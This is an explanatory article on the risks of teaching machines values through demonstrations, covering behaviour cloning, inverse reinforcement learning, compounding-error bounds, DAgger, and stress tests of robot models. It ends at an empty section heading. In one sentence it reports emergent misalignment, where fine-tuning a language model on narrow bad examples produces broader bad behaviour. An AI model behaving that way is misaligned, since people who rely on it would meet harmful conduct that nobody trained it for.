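# Risks of Learning Values from Demonstration

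## What it means to learn values from demonstrations

Learning from demonstration trains a machine on records of someone doing a task. The machine either copies the recorded behavior or infers the purpose behind it. Researchers also call this imitation learning or apprenticeship learning. It has a long history in robotics, and it now makes up most of the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting machines to pursue what people actually want, have also proposed using it to give machines good values, by showing them good conduct so that they learn either the conduct or the reasons for it.

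### Why show rather than tell

People can often do a task well without being able to define what doing it well means. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stays away from the kerb and well clear of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, doesn't change lanes too often, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. An engineer who wants a machine to weigh all this has to put a number on each item, deciding, for example, how many lane changes one extra metre of following distance is worth. People don't teach teenagers to drive by assigning such numbers. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could write the numbers down. They report that, in practice, engineers guess the numbers, watch what the machine does, and adjust them until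 the behaviour looks right.

The driver's goal may be easy to state in English (Abbeel and Ng suggest "personal happiness"), but a machine can't use it until someone expresses it in terms of things the machine can measure. Moral qualities are at least as hard to express this way. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, group a chatbot's helpfulness and harmlessness with a robot's acrobatics as things that are hard to score with a formula and much easier to demonstrate.

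### The basic terms

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Since the rule may involve chance, textbooks write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s.

A demonstration is a record of the situations someone met, in order, and the action they took in each. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the most direct way to make one, in which a person steers a robot or simulated character with a joystick while a computer keeps the log. The demonstrator is whoever or whatever produced the behaviour, which can also be a scripted program or another trained system. Much of the literature calls the demonstrator an "expert", a word that implies more skill than it should. The learner receives only the log, not the reasoning behind the actions.

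A reward function gives situations or outcomes a numerical score, higher for better, and is a formal stand-in for what an agent values. A driver's reward function might subtract an enormous amount for hitting someone and a little for arriving late. A machine that has a reward function and a way to find out how the world responds to its actions can work out a policy that scores well. Doing this by trial and error is called reinforcement learning.

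The training distribution is the mix of situations in the records, including how often each occurs. It depends on where the recording took place and how the demonstrator behaves. For example, careful drivers don't drift onto the verge, so recordings of them contain no views from there. Distribution shift is any difference between this mix and the one the machine encounters in use.

### Copying the action

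Behaviour cloning is the plainer way to use the records. Engineers cut the recordings into separate pairs, each a situation with the action the demonstrator took in it, and shuffle them. They start with a policy, usually a neural network whose internal settings are random at first, feed it a situation, and compare its output with the demonstrator's action. When the choice is among distinct actions, the usual penalty is

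penalty = −ln π(a | s)

where a is what the demonstrator did in s. Suppose the driver braked. A policy that gave braking a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69. At 0.9 the penalty drops to 0.11, and at 0.99 to 0.01. (For something continuous, like a steering angle, engineers typically use the squared distance between the two angles.) The training program nudges the settings in whichever direction lowers the average penalty over a batch of pairs, moves to the next batch, and goes round many times.

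The penalty is an average over the pairs in the log, so the policy could do anything in a situation outside the log without raising it. The penalty also doesn't depend on the consequences of a mismatch. One that would kill somebody adds as much to the penalty as a harmless one, provided the policy gave the demonstrator's action the same probability in both cases.

### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The argument for this less direct approach is that a reward function should transfer to new situations better than copied behaviour does. Traffic is different every time, so a car can't replay a recorded drive, but a car with the driver's priorities could plan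 a new drive on any road. Abbeel and Ng appeal to the whole field's presumption that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

In Abbeel and Ng's method, the designer first lists features, which are measurable facts about a situation, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. They assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. The algorithm calculates from the recordings how much of each feature the driver accumulates on an average drive, with later moments counting for less, and then begins a loop.

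1. Start with any policy and compute its tally.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. These weights are the current guess at the demonstrator's reward.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and compute its tally.
4. Return to step 2, and stop once no choice of weights gives the demonstrator more than a tiny margin, ε.

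At that point some mixture of the policies has a tally within ε of the demonstrator's. A policy's total reward is the weights multiplied by its tally, so two policies with nearly equal tallies earn nearly equal reward for any true weights whose overall size stays within a fixed bound. The learner can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards, without anyone knowing the true weights.

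Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's actual reward function. The guarantee depends on matching the tallies, and many sets of weights can account for the same driving, a problem called underdetermination. A procedure meant to infer values can therefore reproduce the behaviour but learn the wrong values. The guarantee also applies only to the environment in which the algorithm computed the tallies, and it weakens if the driver cares about something the designer left off the list of features.

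Every method of learning values from demonstrations must also assume something about how behaviour relates to values. Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal, while Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the demonstrator was trying to do well by the reward function.

### Language models are imitators too

Training a language model fits the same scheme as training a robot. The model writes one token at a time, each a word or a piece of one. In Sun and van der Schaar's description, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation is the old text with that token added. This makes the language model a policy. For example, after "The color of the sky" it adds "is", and then "blue".

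In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, under the same penalty as in the braking driver example above. The demonstrators are everyone who wrote the text, few of whom thought of their writing as a demonstration. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitation underlies most language-model training.

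Supervised fine-tuning repeats this process on a smaller, hand-picked collection of prompts with good responses. The training objective in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) is the sum of −log p(response | prompt) over the collection. This is behaviour cloning, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Many developers begin teaching values deliberately at this stage. Some write a document describing how the model should behave. According to Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), the standard approach is then to fine-tune on demonstrations that fit the document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a broader mixture for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It includes example answers to difficult questions, documents about the character Anthropic intends, and a good deal of reinforcement learning. They judge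 that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough by themselves. One reason to expect this, given in *What Broke & Why* (2026), is that the model learns to copy the expert's path without learning why it was good or what to do when no example matches.

Besides training a model to copy demonstrations, developers also ask people which of two answers is better, because that is usually easier than writing a perfect answer. They then fit a reward function to these choices and train the model against it. Sun and van der Schaar count this as inverse reinforcement learning, since it infers an objective from human feedback. As Wulfmeier and colleagues point out, the process still starts from a model trained by imitation, and the training objective commonly keeps the result close to that model.

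### A car at a crossing

Suppose a company wants a car that behaves well at pedestrian crossings. It records drivers outside a school when children are arriving and leaving. Traffic is heavy, so there is always a car ahead, and it stops whenever someone is crossing. A police officer steps up to the crossing when children want to use it and goes back inside when they have gone. The recordings show the road ahead and the dashboard, where a small lamp lights up when the car's own brake light is on. Every driver stops when someone is crossing and carries on when nobody is.

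Here are four rules that fit the recordings:

1. Stop for pedestrians.
2. Stop when the car ahead stops.
3. Stop when one's own brake light is on.
4. Stop where police are near.

The third rule looks absurd because any human knows that braking turns on the lamp, but the log doesn't contain that knowledge. In the recordings, the lamp and braking coincide except in the first instant of each stop, so a policy that follows the lamp scores almost perfectly on them. On the road, it would never begin to brake. The fourth rule is plausible and may be the true explanation for some of the drivers.

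Outside the school at half past eight, nothing much separates the four. Elsewhere they come apart:

| Situation | Stop for pedestrians | Stop when the car ahead stops | Stop when own brake light is on | Stop where police are near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight, one person on the crossing, nobody else about | Stops | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| A van ahead pulls in just beyond an empty crossing | Drives on | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
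| A faulty switch lights the brake light near an empty crossing | Drives on | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| A police car stands beside an empty crossing | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |

The first row is the case in which people are killed. Another thousand hours of recording on the same street at the same times would not help, because behaviour cloning penalises rules 1, 2 and 4 equally and rule 3 only slightly more. Which rule the network learns would depend on something other than how well it fits the recordings, such as which pattern is easiest to learn.

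### Behaving well and having good values

The company might announce that its car "has learned to stop for pedestrians". That could mean that the car does what the drivers did, on streets like the recorded one. Rule 1, 2 or 4 is enough for that. It could also mean that the car does what good drivers would do in places quite unlike the recorded street, including the empty road at midnight. Only rule 1 is enough for that. Or it could mean that the car stops for the reason a good driver stops, which is presumably that the driver doesn't want to hurt anyone. Rule 1 isn't enough for this, because it only covers people at crossings and so leaves out a child running out between parked cars or someone lying in the road fifty metres past the crossing.

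A machine can hold a value without having feelings. A self-driving car values avoiding harm to people if it selects its actions because they avoid harm, whatever the situation. Good values don't guarantee good behaviour, since even a driver who cares deeply about pedestrians can fail to see one in fog.

Knowing what a system values is useful in practice because it helps predict what the system will do in situations nobody has tested. If a car did the right thing in every possible situation, its values would seem to hardly matter for road safety, but nobody can test every possible situation. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, makes a similar distinction for chatbots between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.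 It treats competence as critical for predicting what a model will do in future. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) uses an analogy with arithmetic, in which perfectly predicting how people answer maths questions, including their mistakes, would not make a system good at maths.

In the constitution it wrote for Claude, Anthropic hopes for "genuine understanding" of the document's values, not only adherence to them. Its reason is that values merely imposed from outside seem likely to be brittle. That is plausible for people, but whether it is also true of models is an empirical question.

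### How it goes wrong

Some failures would happen even if every recorded driver behaved well. In compounding error, a car approaches the crossing slightly too far to the left, sees a view that no recording contains, and makes a slightly worse choice that takes it further left. Even a car that makes no mistakes may encounter a scene missing from the recordings. A car that brakes because the brake lamp is lit shows causal confusion, which means acting on a cue that accompanied the drivers' braking without causing it. A separate problem is that either concern for pedestrians or fear of a fine could have caused the braking, and understanding brake lamps doesn't help to choose between them. A car might also learn only the outward form of good conduct, stopping at the white line for three seconds and then pulling away with someone still on the crossing.

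Human drivers make mistakes and sometimes behave badly. If they brake late because they are tired, inverse reinforcement learning may infer that they like braking late, while behaviour cloning will produce a car that brakes late. If they cut off cyclists on purpose, the learner can interpret their behaviour correctly and still learn something nobody should want. In language models, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example can lead to many other kinds of bad behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Even a learner that copied without error would reproduce its demonstrators as they are, which may or may not be safe once the machine is very capable.

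## How small copying errors build up

When a program that reads handwritten postcodes misreads one envelope, the next envelope is the same as it would have been anyway. Driving is different, because a car that steers slightly too far left changes what its own camera will show a moment later. Compounding error, in which each small copying mistake makes the next more likely, is therefore a distribution shift that the learner causes itself. It can happen on the very street where the recording took place, with the weather and the traffic unchanged. (Snow on a street recorded in summer is a shift that comes from the world, which is a separate problem.)

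Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, the standard analysis of the problem, that the loss in performance from copying errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

### Where the square comes from

Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (worst possible). Averaged over the steps in the demonstrator's recordings, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε. For simplicity, suppose also that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation.

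Now start the learner and the demonstrator from the same place. Until the learner first picks a different action, the two are in identical situations and run up identical costs. The chance of a first slip somewhere in the run is at most Tε, which is what the chances at the separate steps add up to. After the slip there is no guarantee at all. The learner may be somewhere no recording covers, and may do badly at every remaining step, which costs at most T. So

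expected extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how long a mistake can keep adding to the total loss. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the loss does grow this way.

Suppose a learner has probability ε = 0.0001 of slipping at each step of a task with T = 1,000 steps. In the worst case it never recovers, so every step after a slip is also wrong. Step t is then wrong if a slip has happened by step t, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Summing over all 1,000 steps gives about 48 wrong steps on average. A learner that slips just as often but recovers at once averages Tε = 0.1 wrong steps.

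| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps, no recovery | Expected wrong steps, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 1 |

The average of 48 comes from about one run in ten, which goes wrong for some 500 steps, while the rest contain no slip. Recovering by luck barely lowers this average. Ross and colleagues cite an example, due to Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before, so one slip makes everything after it wrong until a second slip happens to undo the first. With the same ε and T, the formula for that example gives about 47.

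Both learners in the table get the same score on the recorded data, so an engineer who tests only on recordings can't tell them apart. Closing the gap through more accurate copying alone would be hard. The learner that can't recover would have to slip 500 times less often, about once in five million steps, to bring its 48 down to 0.1.

### Teaching a car to get back into its lane

Engineers ran into the problem about twenty years before Ross and Bagnell analysed it. ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for around five minutes while the network learned to match the steering to the camera image. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau noted in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person who steers down the middle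 of the road never shows the network how to get back to the middle.

Pomerleau's remedy was to generate the missing views in software. For every camera image, the software made 14 more by shifting the picture by up to 1.25 metres and rotating it by up to 6 degrees, so that the van seemed to be off-centre or pointing the wrong way. The driver had never been in those positions, so for each new image Pomerleau calculated the steering direction that would bring the van to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

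Most of ALVINN's training examples were therefore labeled partly using geometry. This works for lane keeping because everybody agrees where the van should end up. It is much less clear how to calculate the right next step for a person who has just told a lie.

Nearly thirty years later, *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) used 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a simplified overhead drawing of the scene instead of camera images, and it produced a path for a separate controller to follow, so neither vision nor fine control of the car should have been the obstacle. Copying alone still wasn't enough. The car would get stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have edged past.

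Bansal and colleagues attribute this to running the system in a closed loop, where the learner's own actions determine what it encounters next. In an open-loop test, engineers compare the learner's choices with a recording, which those choices don't affect. To supply the missing examples of recovery, Bansal and colleagues altered recorded paths. They kept the start and end of each path, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the result. They discarded curves too tight to be practical. In training, they gave the altered paths a tenth of the weight of real ones, because the network might otherwise have learned to swerve.

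Some of the bent paths ran off the road or into other cars. Bansal and colleagues kept these on purpose and added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, because the real recordings contained no collisions. With these changes, the network drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. But the penalties meant that the engineers had written part of the objective by hand, which learning from demonstrations was supposed to make unnecessary.

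### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

Both Pomerleau and Bansal's team had to guess in advance how their cars would stray. With DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), Ross and colleagues instead let the learner stray and then asked an expert for the correct actions in the situations it reached.

1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy do the task, and record every situation it gets into.
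3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data so far, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Go back to step 2. After enough rounds, keep whichever policy does best on a validation test.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can take control some of the time, because a bad first policy may otherwise fill the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

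Ross and colleagues prove that the loss now grows in proportion to T. Their proof replaces the demonstrator with the learner one step at a time, so that in each intermediate run the learner acts for the first few steps and the demonstrator acts for the rest. Giving the learner one more step makes a difference only if the two would act differently at that step. Even then, the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards, so the added loss is at most u, the worst that one wrong action can cause when the demonstrator acts from then on. If ε is now the chance of a disagreement in the situations the learner itself gets into, each of the T replacements adds at most uε on average, and the total added loss is at most uTε.

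If the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small. With u = 1 and the earlier figures, the bound is 0.1. If no one can repair a single wrong action, such as driving a car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

The ε in this bound is also harder to make small than the earlier one, because a single policy has to do well both on the demonstrator's ordinary path and in the unusual situations the learner reaches. DAgger guarantees that, after enough rounds, one of its policies does nearly as well as the best single policy could do on the situations collected.

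Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. With plain copying, recording more laps did not reduce the falls. The laps were nearly all alike, and none contained a near-fall. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off. The researchers also had a learner copy a planning program that plays Super Mario Bros. almost perfectly. The planner always jumps well before it reaches an obstacle, so the learner had no example of what to do when pressed up against one, and it often got stuck there. With DAgger, the learner got better at freeing itself, and the best version covered about 3,000 units of stages that average a little over 4,200.

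DAgger made much less difference in handwriting recognition, where it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The learner read each word letter by letter, using its guess at one letter to help with the next. That guess was only a small part of its input, and the rest was the image of the letter, which its mistakes could not change. Errors compound only when a learner's actions have a large influence on what it encounters next.

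DAgger requires the demonstrator to stay available throughout training, and it requires running a half-trained policy, which is fine in a video game but alarming on a public road. The demonstrator must also know what to do in situations they would never have got into. The planner could do this for any situation in Mario because it had access to the game's internal state, but a person who is shown a photograph and asked for a steering angle can't feel how the car is moving. The task is even stranger for values, because the demonstrator must say how a decent person would act after a wrong that a decent person wouldn't have committed.

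### When longer tasks do no extra harm

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for using methods like DAgger instead of plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the argument doesn't hold under certain conditions.

The earlier bound multiplied the chance of a slip at each step by T to get the chance of a slip anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues instead bound that overall chance, p, directly. They prove that if the policy is trained with the logarithmic penalty, −ln π(a | s), then p shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs, regardless of how long the runs are. The extra loss is at most p times the most that a run can lose. If a task has a fixed amount at stake, such as delivering a parcel, this limit doesn't depend on the length of the run. If every step can add up to 1 to the loss, the limit grows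 in proportion to T, which is as good as DAgger achieves.

A longer task gives more chances to slip, but p can stay the same because a longer recording also contains more evidence about the same rule. The table above keeps the error rate at 0.0001 per step for every task length. For p to stay the same in that example, the error rate per step would have to fall as the task got longer, which longer recordings make possible under Foster and colleagues' conditions.

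The conditions carry a good deal of the weight:

- The learner's network must be capable of representing the demonstrator's policy exactly.
- The same network, with the same settings, must act at every step. If each step has a separate policy to learn, the quadratic growth comes back.
- The demonstrator must act predictably. With a demonstrator who sometimes acts at random, p is no longer the right thing to measure, the loss shrinks only like 1/√n, and the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of T after all.

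Foster and colleagues show that, when the conditions hold, no method of asking the demonstrator for corrections can beat plain copying in general. Asking for corrections can still work better on particular tasks. In one of their examples, the demonstrator's first move is too complicated to copy well, but the second move can easily make up for a bad first one.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. Learners controlling a simulated walking figure and playing the Atari game BeamRider did no worse relative to their demonstrators as the task got longer. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the learner did get worse with length, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer sequences needing a more complicated policy. But in all of these tests the demonstrator was a neural network with the same architecture as the learner, which guaranteed that the first condition held,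 and nobody can arrange that when the demonstrator is a human driver. Foster and colleagues also note that if the network can only approximate the demonstrator, the misfit, on one natural measure, is again multiplied by the length of the task. The result is therefore a strong reason to doubt that copying *must* get worse with length, but a weaker reason to expect that it won't in any given application.

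### Actions that never match exactly

A policy that chooses between braking and not braking can match the driver exactly, but one that sets a steering angle will always be slightly off, perhaps by a hundredth of a degree, from the first step of every run. The chance p of a departure somewhere in the run is then 1, so Foster and colleagues' argument no longer helps. The outcome depends instead on whether tiny departures grow or die away.

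Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small copying errors can grow exponentially, even in a world where the effect of any disturbance fades quickly on its own. They construct tasks on which any smooth, predictable policy that reacts only to the present situation can end up, after T steps, with an error at least on the order of 1.05^T times the smallest error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. If the world isn't stable by itself, the factor becomes 2^T, and no method of learning from the demonstrator's recordings alone avoids it.

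The proof uses two worlds that the learner can't tell apart. Here is a version with numbers put in. In each world there is an offset that ought to be zero, and at each step the world multiplies it:

- in world A, by 1.4 + a
- in world B, by −0.9 + a

where a is how strongly the learner's own action responds to the offset. The demonstrator knows which world it is and uses a = −1.4 in A or a = 0.9 in B, either of which wipes out the offset at once. But on the part of the recordings where this skill would matter, the offset is already zero, so they don't reveal a. To make the offset shrink, the learner needs a below −0.4 in world A and above −0.1 in world B. No number is both. The best compromise, −0.25, makes the offset grow by 15% per step in either world, and in 50 steps that turns a millimetre into more than a metre.

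Doing nothing would have been safe in both worlds, because a link between the offset and a second quantity keeps the system stable. The demonstrator's visible actions happen to cancel that link, so a learner that copies them cancels it too. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a task of this kind, a learner trained by plain copying got worse at the task during training even as its error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions did better than every trained policy they tried.

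A result like this concerns the worst case. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its copying errors didn't build up on longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain copying is safe if the demonstrator's policy keeps the system stable and the recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. Still, the gap between error on recordings and error in use also appears outside contrived examples. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) analyses the low-level controller that carries out a robot's commands and finds that a stiff, lightly damped controller amplifies copying errors more than a soft, heavily damped one. Someone who chooses the controller's settings by error on recordings alone can therefore choose the wrong ones.

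Many robot models round their actions, so that a steering angle becomes a choice from a list. This doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the rounding is itself an error that can grow. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that this error grows only polynomially, like some fixed power of T, provided that the system is stable and the policy doesn't react too sharply to small changes. This rate falls between Foster and colleagues' result and the exponential one.

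### Looking less often, and shaking the demonstrator

In the two-world example, the learner's own reactions make the offset grow, so one remedy is for it to react less often. In action chunking, the policy observes once, then carries out several predicted actions before observing again. If the world damps disturbances by itself, the error has time to shrink between observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that fairly short chunks are then enough to stop errors from compounding.

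In tests on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. Predicting long chunks but using only the first action helped much less. The arm had a low-level controller that pulled it towards each commanded position, which provided the stability the theorem requires. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal without such a controller, chunking performed very badly.

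For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the recordings instead. While the demonstrator acts, a computer adds a small random push to each action but records only the intended action. The pushes knock the demonstrator slightly off course, so the recordings include real recoveries, which Pomerleau had to calculate. Because the pushes enter through the same controls as the learner's future mistakes, they tend to move the system in the directions in which those mistakes will grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the learner trains on a mix of clean and disturbed runs, its error in use exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows at most in proportion to T. On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as DAgger, without anyone having to watch the learner. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined the result.

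This result doesn't contradict the finding that nothing works in an unstable world, because that finding assumed demonstrations recorded without pushes. The result also depends on a demonstrator who can recover from the pushes and a world that responds smoothly to them. Zhang and colleagues say random pushes may be unwelcome on very dexterous robots. Few people would agree to drive children in a car that was being pushed at random.

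Later work has complicated the explanation of why chunking helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy that acts on old observations limits compounding exactly as well as a chunked one, at least in smooth, predictable systems. In experiments reported in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), measures against compounding changed the best chunk length only modestly, except when there were just 100 demonstrations. The best length depended more on whether the demonstrator's actions were based on things other than the present situation. Chunking may well be popular for several reasons, and its success on a robot is weak evidence that compounding was the problem.

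The car at the school crossing has both kinds of problem. Whether to stop is a choice between two options, so Foster and colleagues' result is relevant if the network can represent the rule the drivers followed. The steering angle is never exactly right, so whether errors build up depends on whether the car and the road damp small offsets and whether the recordings include any recoveries. A language model picks each token from a finite list, much as the car chooses whether to stop, so the exponential results don't directly apply. But human writers aren't predictable, and the model may not be able to represent how they write. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for returning to training on the learner's own output, with feedback from an expert, when that feedback is noisy.

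### Drifting with the right aim

Even if a car has learned to stop for pedestrians, as its makers intended, it can still drift left on the way to a crossing, arrive with two wheels on the pavement, fail to recognise a person from that angle, and hit them. We could not infer from the collision what the car was trying to do.

Inferring the drivers' values instead of copying their actions wouldn't necessarily have helped. The exponential bounds that Simchowitz and colleagues prove also cover inverse reinforcement learning, unless the learner can interact further with the world. They even cover a learner that already has the true reward function. Its aim is as accurate as a reward function can make it, but it still drifts because it can't predict how the world will respond to its corrections.

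An engineer can often tell the two failures apart by putting the car back in the middle of its lane just before the crossing. If it then stops for people, the problem was drift, and recordings of drivers steering back into the lane should help. If the car has instead learned to stop where police are near, it will drive through the midnight crossing even from the middle of its lane, and those recordings won't change that.

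## Scenes and events missing from the demonstrations

A car that copied its drivers perfectly would never drift out of its lane, but it could still come across a fallen tree in the road. If none of the recorded drivers met a fallen tree, this is a distribution shift that comes from the world. An unfamiliar scene is this kind of shift if the demonstrator would run into it too, whereas the cause is compounding error if only the learner would end up there.

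The quadratic bound and the results that improve on it assume that the learner acts in the same world as the demonstrator. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point out that these results guarantee nothing once that assumption fails. If the situations a good driver would meet in the new setting don't overlap at all with the recorded ones, even unlimited recordings can't determine the right actions there.

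*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes changes in the task, the environment and the robot's body. For a self-driving car, an unfamiliar instruction from a passenger changes the task, ice on the road changes the environment, and a trailer changes the body. Some dangers, such as a child running out between parked cars, are part of the ordinary environment but so rare that most recordings lack them. Several changes can also happen at once, which makes it hard to tell which one the learner failed to handle.

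### Stress tests on simulated robots

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it to copy demonstrations. By 2025, many of these models succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated manipulation tasks. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests models on the same tasks they were trained on, with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice.

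Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tried larger changes on ten models, one kind of change at a time. Here are the success rates, in percent, for three of the models that did best on the original tasks:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
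| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Noise in the image | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Some changes turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, while others doubled its distance. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. A version without the wrist camera scored only 16.8% when the viewpoint changed.

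Rewording the instruction did comparatively little damage to OpenVLA-OFT's performance because the model was hardly using the words. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. They then asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the soup.

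Zhou and colleagues saw much the same thing. When they replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. They tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, and success rates collapsed when they moved the objects or modified the task. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks when the objects were moved.

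In the recorded scenes, following the instruction looks the same as repeating the usual movement. Before these tests, anyone watching the robot fetch salad dressing on request would therefore have said that it was following the instruction.

It is less clear how far this applies to robots in general. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, object that follow-up tests of this kind keep LIBERO's original training data, which invites overfitting. Scores have also risen since. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that scored 87.8% across the changes in LIBERO-Plus, with π0.5 2.1 points behind. The ΔWAM model succeeded 96.2% of the time from changed starting poses, which had been one of the worst categories a year earlier. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remain unsolved.

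### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The best results on real robots differ greatly from those of the 2025 stress tests. *π0.5* (2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence tested wheeled robots in three homes that were absent from the training data. In all three, the robots consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, clothes in the laundry basket and loose items in a drawer, tasks that often took two to five minutes.

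Two experiments help explain why. In the first, the company varied the number of places where it had recorded wheeled robots from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of training examples the same. Performance generally rose with the number of places. With 104, the model did about as well as one whose training included the test homes, so being in an unfamiliar home no longer noticeably reduced performance on these chores.

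In the second experiment, the company removed the rest of the training data, which included recordings of other kinds of robot, and images and text from the web. Performance dropped sharply, even for a model trained on recordings from the test homes. Removing only the web data made no significant difference to the household chores, but it made the robot much worse at picking out kinds of object it had never handled. The full model still failed in some situations, such as when it faced unfamiliar drawer handles or when the robot's own arm hid a spill.

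A later model from the same company could also go against its training data. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes, so that they could train on clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones. A model trained on such a mix without labels tends to average the good and bad attempts. The labels let it learn what a poor attempt looks like, and the operator can ask for a fast, high-quality one with no mistakes. The model can also receive a generated picture of how the scene should look a few moments later.

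In four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than its predecessors. The robots in the training data always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so Ai and colleagues also tested instructions to do the opposite. Earlier models had difficulty with this, and π0.7 did far better. It needed the generated pictures for another reversal, moving food from the microwave to the fridge.

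π0.7 also transferred shirt folding to a different robot, a large two-armed one for which it had no laundry-folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for experienced human operators trying the task on that robot for the first time.

These are the company's own tests, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with such broad training data it is hard to tell how new a test instruction is. The model may have succeeded partly because the data left fewer things unfamiliar. That is useful in a kitchen, but it makes the success weaker evidence of how the model would handle something truly strange.

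### Rare dangers on the road

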